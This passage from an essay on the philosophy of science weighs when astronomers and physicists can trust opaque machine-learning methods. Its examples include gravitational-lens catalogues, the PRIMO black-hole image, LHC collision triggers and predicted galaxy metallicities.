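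Duede's other example is less conclusive, because earth scientists can't prove a theory in this way. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Three measures of stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. This is a good reason to study those measures, but it doesn't show that they cause aftershocks. The network might have given high scores to places near the original earthquake, where stress changes also tend to be large. Scientists have to test any theory based on those measures separately, as Duede would agree.

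A single lens candidate fits Duede's distinction well. The network picks out an image, and astronomers no longer need its score once a lens model and spectra provide evidence that gravity bent the light.

A statistic about all lenses also depends on the lenses that the search missed. If a network finds disc lenses only half as often as elliptical ones, a catalogue of 90 elliptical and 10 disc lenses implies that discs make up about 18% of the total, not 10%, even if spectra confirm every entry. The evidence for the percentage therefore includes the network's choices, which are not part of the evidence for any single lens.

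Whether a use of the network's catalogue counts as discovery can therefore change when someone downloads it for a new purpose. Astronomers don't necessarily have to examine how the network works at that point. They could measure how often it finds each kind of lens, for example by checking a large enough random sample of the images it rejected. Duede is stricter than the reliabilists about this kind of evidence. He thinks a good record is enough to decide what to pursue, but usually not enough to meet scientists' standards for a finding. Opinion polls and many medical tests rest on records of that kind, so his standard seems too strict when the sample is random and the conditions stay the same.

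### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder want to know when astronomers can rely on a method they can't explain. Their main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. The telescopes sample only part of the incoming radio signal, so many different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps. In July 2026, they proposed four conditions:

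- C1: the training data are large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- C2: researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- C3: researchers first test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- C4: the results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

C1 to C3 are enough for familiar cases, such as observing M87's black hole again at the same resolution. For new ones, such as producing sharper images than anyone has checked before, astronomers also need C4. When the relevant conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to push for explainable methods. Astronomers can judge the results against other evidence, and can use opaque methods to speed up analysis that currently takes years.

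They use the algorithm PRIMO to show how the conditions can fail. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes and produced an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. It isn't a neural network, and they consider the algorithm itself fairly transparent. But it depends on complicated simulations. Its developers also set the black hole's mass partly from the earlier analysis of the same data, so any agreement between the new image and the old one isn't fully independent. The extra detail is finer than the telescopes could measure, so astronomers have nothing to compare it with.

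None of the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy passed all 11 observational tests, and scientists don't know whether the problem lies in the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods. An algorithm trained on those simulations could learn their mistakes, no matter how well people understood the algorithm.

The difficult part of C4 is independence. Suppose two methods each give a false result 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same case only 0.25% of the time. If they share a flaw that causes false results in 4% of cases, they are wrong together at least 4% of the time, and their agreement is only slightly better evidence than a single result. Doboszewski and Elder require researchers to demonstrate independence, which is hard with two opaque networks because different designs and training sets don't guarantee that the networks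 rely on different features. For instance, all five Euclid networks ranked lenses with disc-shaped galaxies lower. A spectrum is a much better check because it doesn't depend on how the image looks.

Doboszewski and Elder would consider a detection based mainly on machine learning "rather unreliable" without other evidence or an argument for its reliability. The extra detail in PRIMO's image could still be useful as a prediction to test with a future telescope. A network's classification of an ancient merger could also be useful as a prediction, although astronomers may never get the observation needed to test it.

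Explanations may be especially valuable in these cases, though they can reveal what a classification assumes without showing that the assumption is true. If astronomers learned that the network identifies ancient mergers by faint tails of stars, they could look beyond the score and ask whether tails would survive that long and whether other events produce them. They would still need evidence that tails indicated mergers when the universe was younger.

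Creel describes a case in which an opaque program could destroy the evidence needed to check it. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, produces about 600 million collisions a second, and physicists keep only about 100. Some physicists called the prospect of a deep network making that choice "a nightmare". They could save some collisions at random as a check, but if a new particle appeared in one collision in a billion and they saved one random collision a second, they would wait about 32 years on average to save one that contained it. Knowing what the network tends to discard would be much more useful here than in the asteroid search, where the archived images remain available.

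### What an explanation adds

People who want explanations even from reliable models give several reasons, and the most practical is that explanations help to correct errors. Ntampaka and colleagues distinguish two faults that astronomers often confuse. An overfitted model has learned the noise in its training data, so it does worse on held-out images. An overspecialised model has learned details of a simulation that aren't true of real galaxies. Held-out images from the same simulation contain the same details, so the model still does well on them. Ntampaka and colleagues consider it essential to investigate how a model works, even if some gaps remain.

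Explanations are probably not essential for correcting a classifier. Astronomers repaired a galaxy classifier for the Dark Energy Survey by retraining it on a few hundred labelled images, without finding out which feature had caused the problem. Explanations matter more when labels are scarce or when people don't yet know that anything is wrong.

Another reason is that people may need to contest a decision. Creel cites the European Union's data protection law, in force since May 2018, as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Doboszewski and Elder point out that the stakes are lower in astronomy than in medicine or criminal justice. Even so, an astronomer whose target loses telescope time because of a low score may want to object. If the committee allocating the time can cite only the network's track record, the astronomer can argue that the target is unlike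 the others in that record, but can't point to a mistake in this judgement.

The explanations now available don't always give people a reason to accept a system's judgement. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. A heat map might show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis of cancer, but if the doctor has already looked at that part and seen nothing wrong, the map gives them no reason to change their mind.

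Scientists also want to understand nature, and a correct output may not help them. Creel notes that explaining how a mechanism works requires knowing its parts and how they affect one another, which inputs and outputs alone don't provide. The physicists who proposed a network for sorting collisions expected it to offer little insight into new physics.

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024), the astronomer David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar argue that the answer depends on how machine learning is used. Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by its predictions on held-out data, while scientists also care whether its parts correspond to anything real. Hogg and Villar think flexible models can make results more trustworthy when they account for a nuisance, such as a background signal or the quirks of an instrument, because nobody needs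 to understand the nuisance for its own sake and a rigid formula might describe it badly. They worry more about networks whose outputs become data for later studies, and about networks that imitate physical simulations, because they think these imitations can amplify confirmation bias.

The metallicities that Wu's network predicted from galaxy images show how that last problem can arise. Real metallicities in the sample varied with a standard deviation of about 0.207 dex, and the network's typical error was 0.087. If it gives the best average guess for each image, its predictions vary less than the real values, with a standard deviation of

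√(0.207² − 0.087²) ≈ 0.188.

If the true and predicted metallicities both follow bell curves, about 0.8% of the galaxies lie more than 0.5 dex below the average, but only about 0.4% of the predictions do. An astronomer who counted very metal-poor galaxies from the predictions would find about half as many as exist, even though the network was as accurate as promised. Wu designed the network so that people could inspect its features, but inspecting them wouldn't prevent this error. To correct the count, the astronomer would need to know how the predictions differ from the true values, which requires spectra for a representative sample of galaxies.
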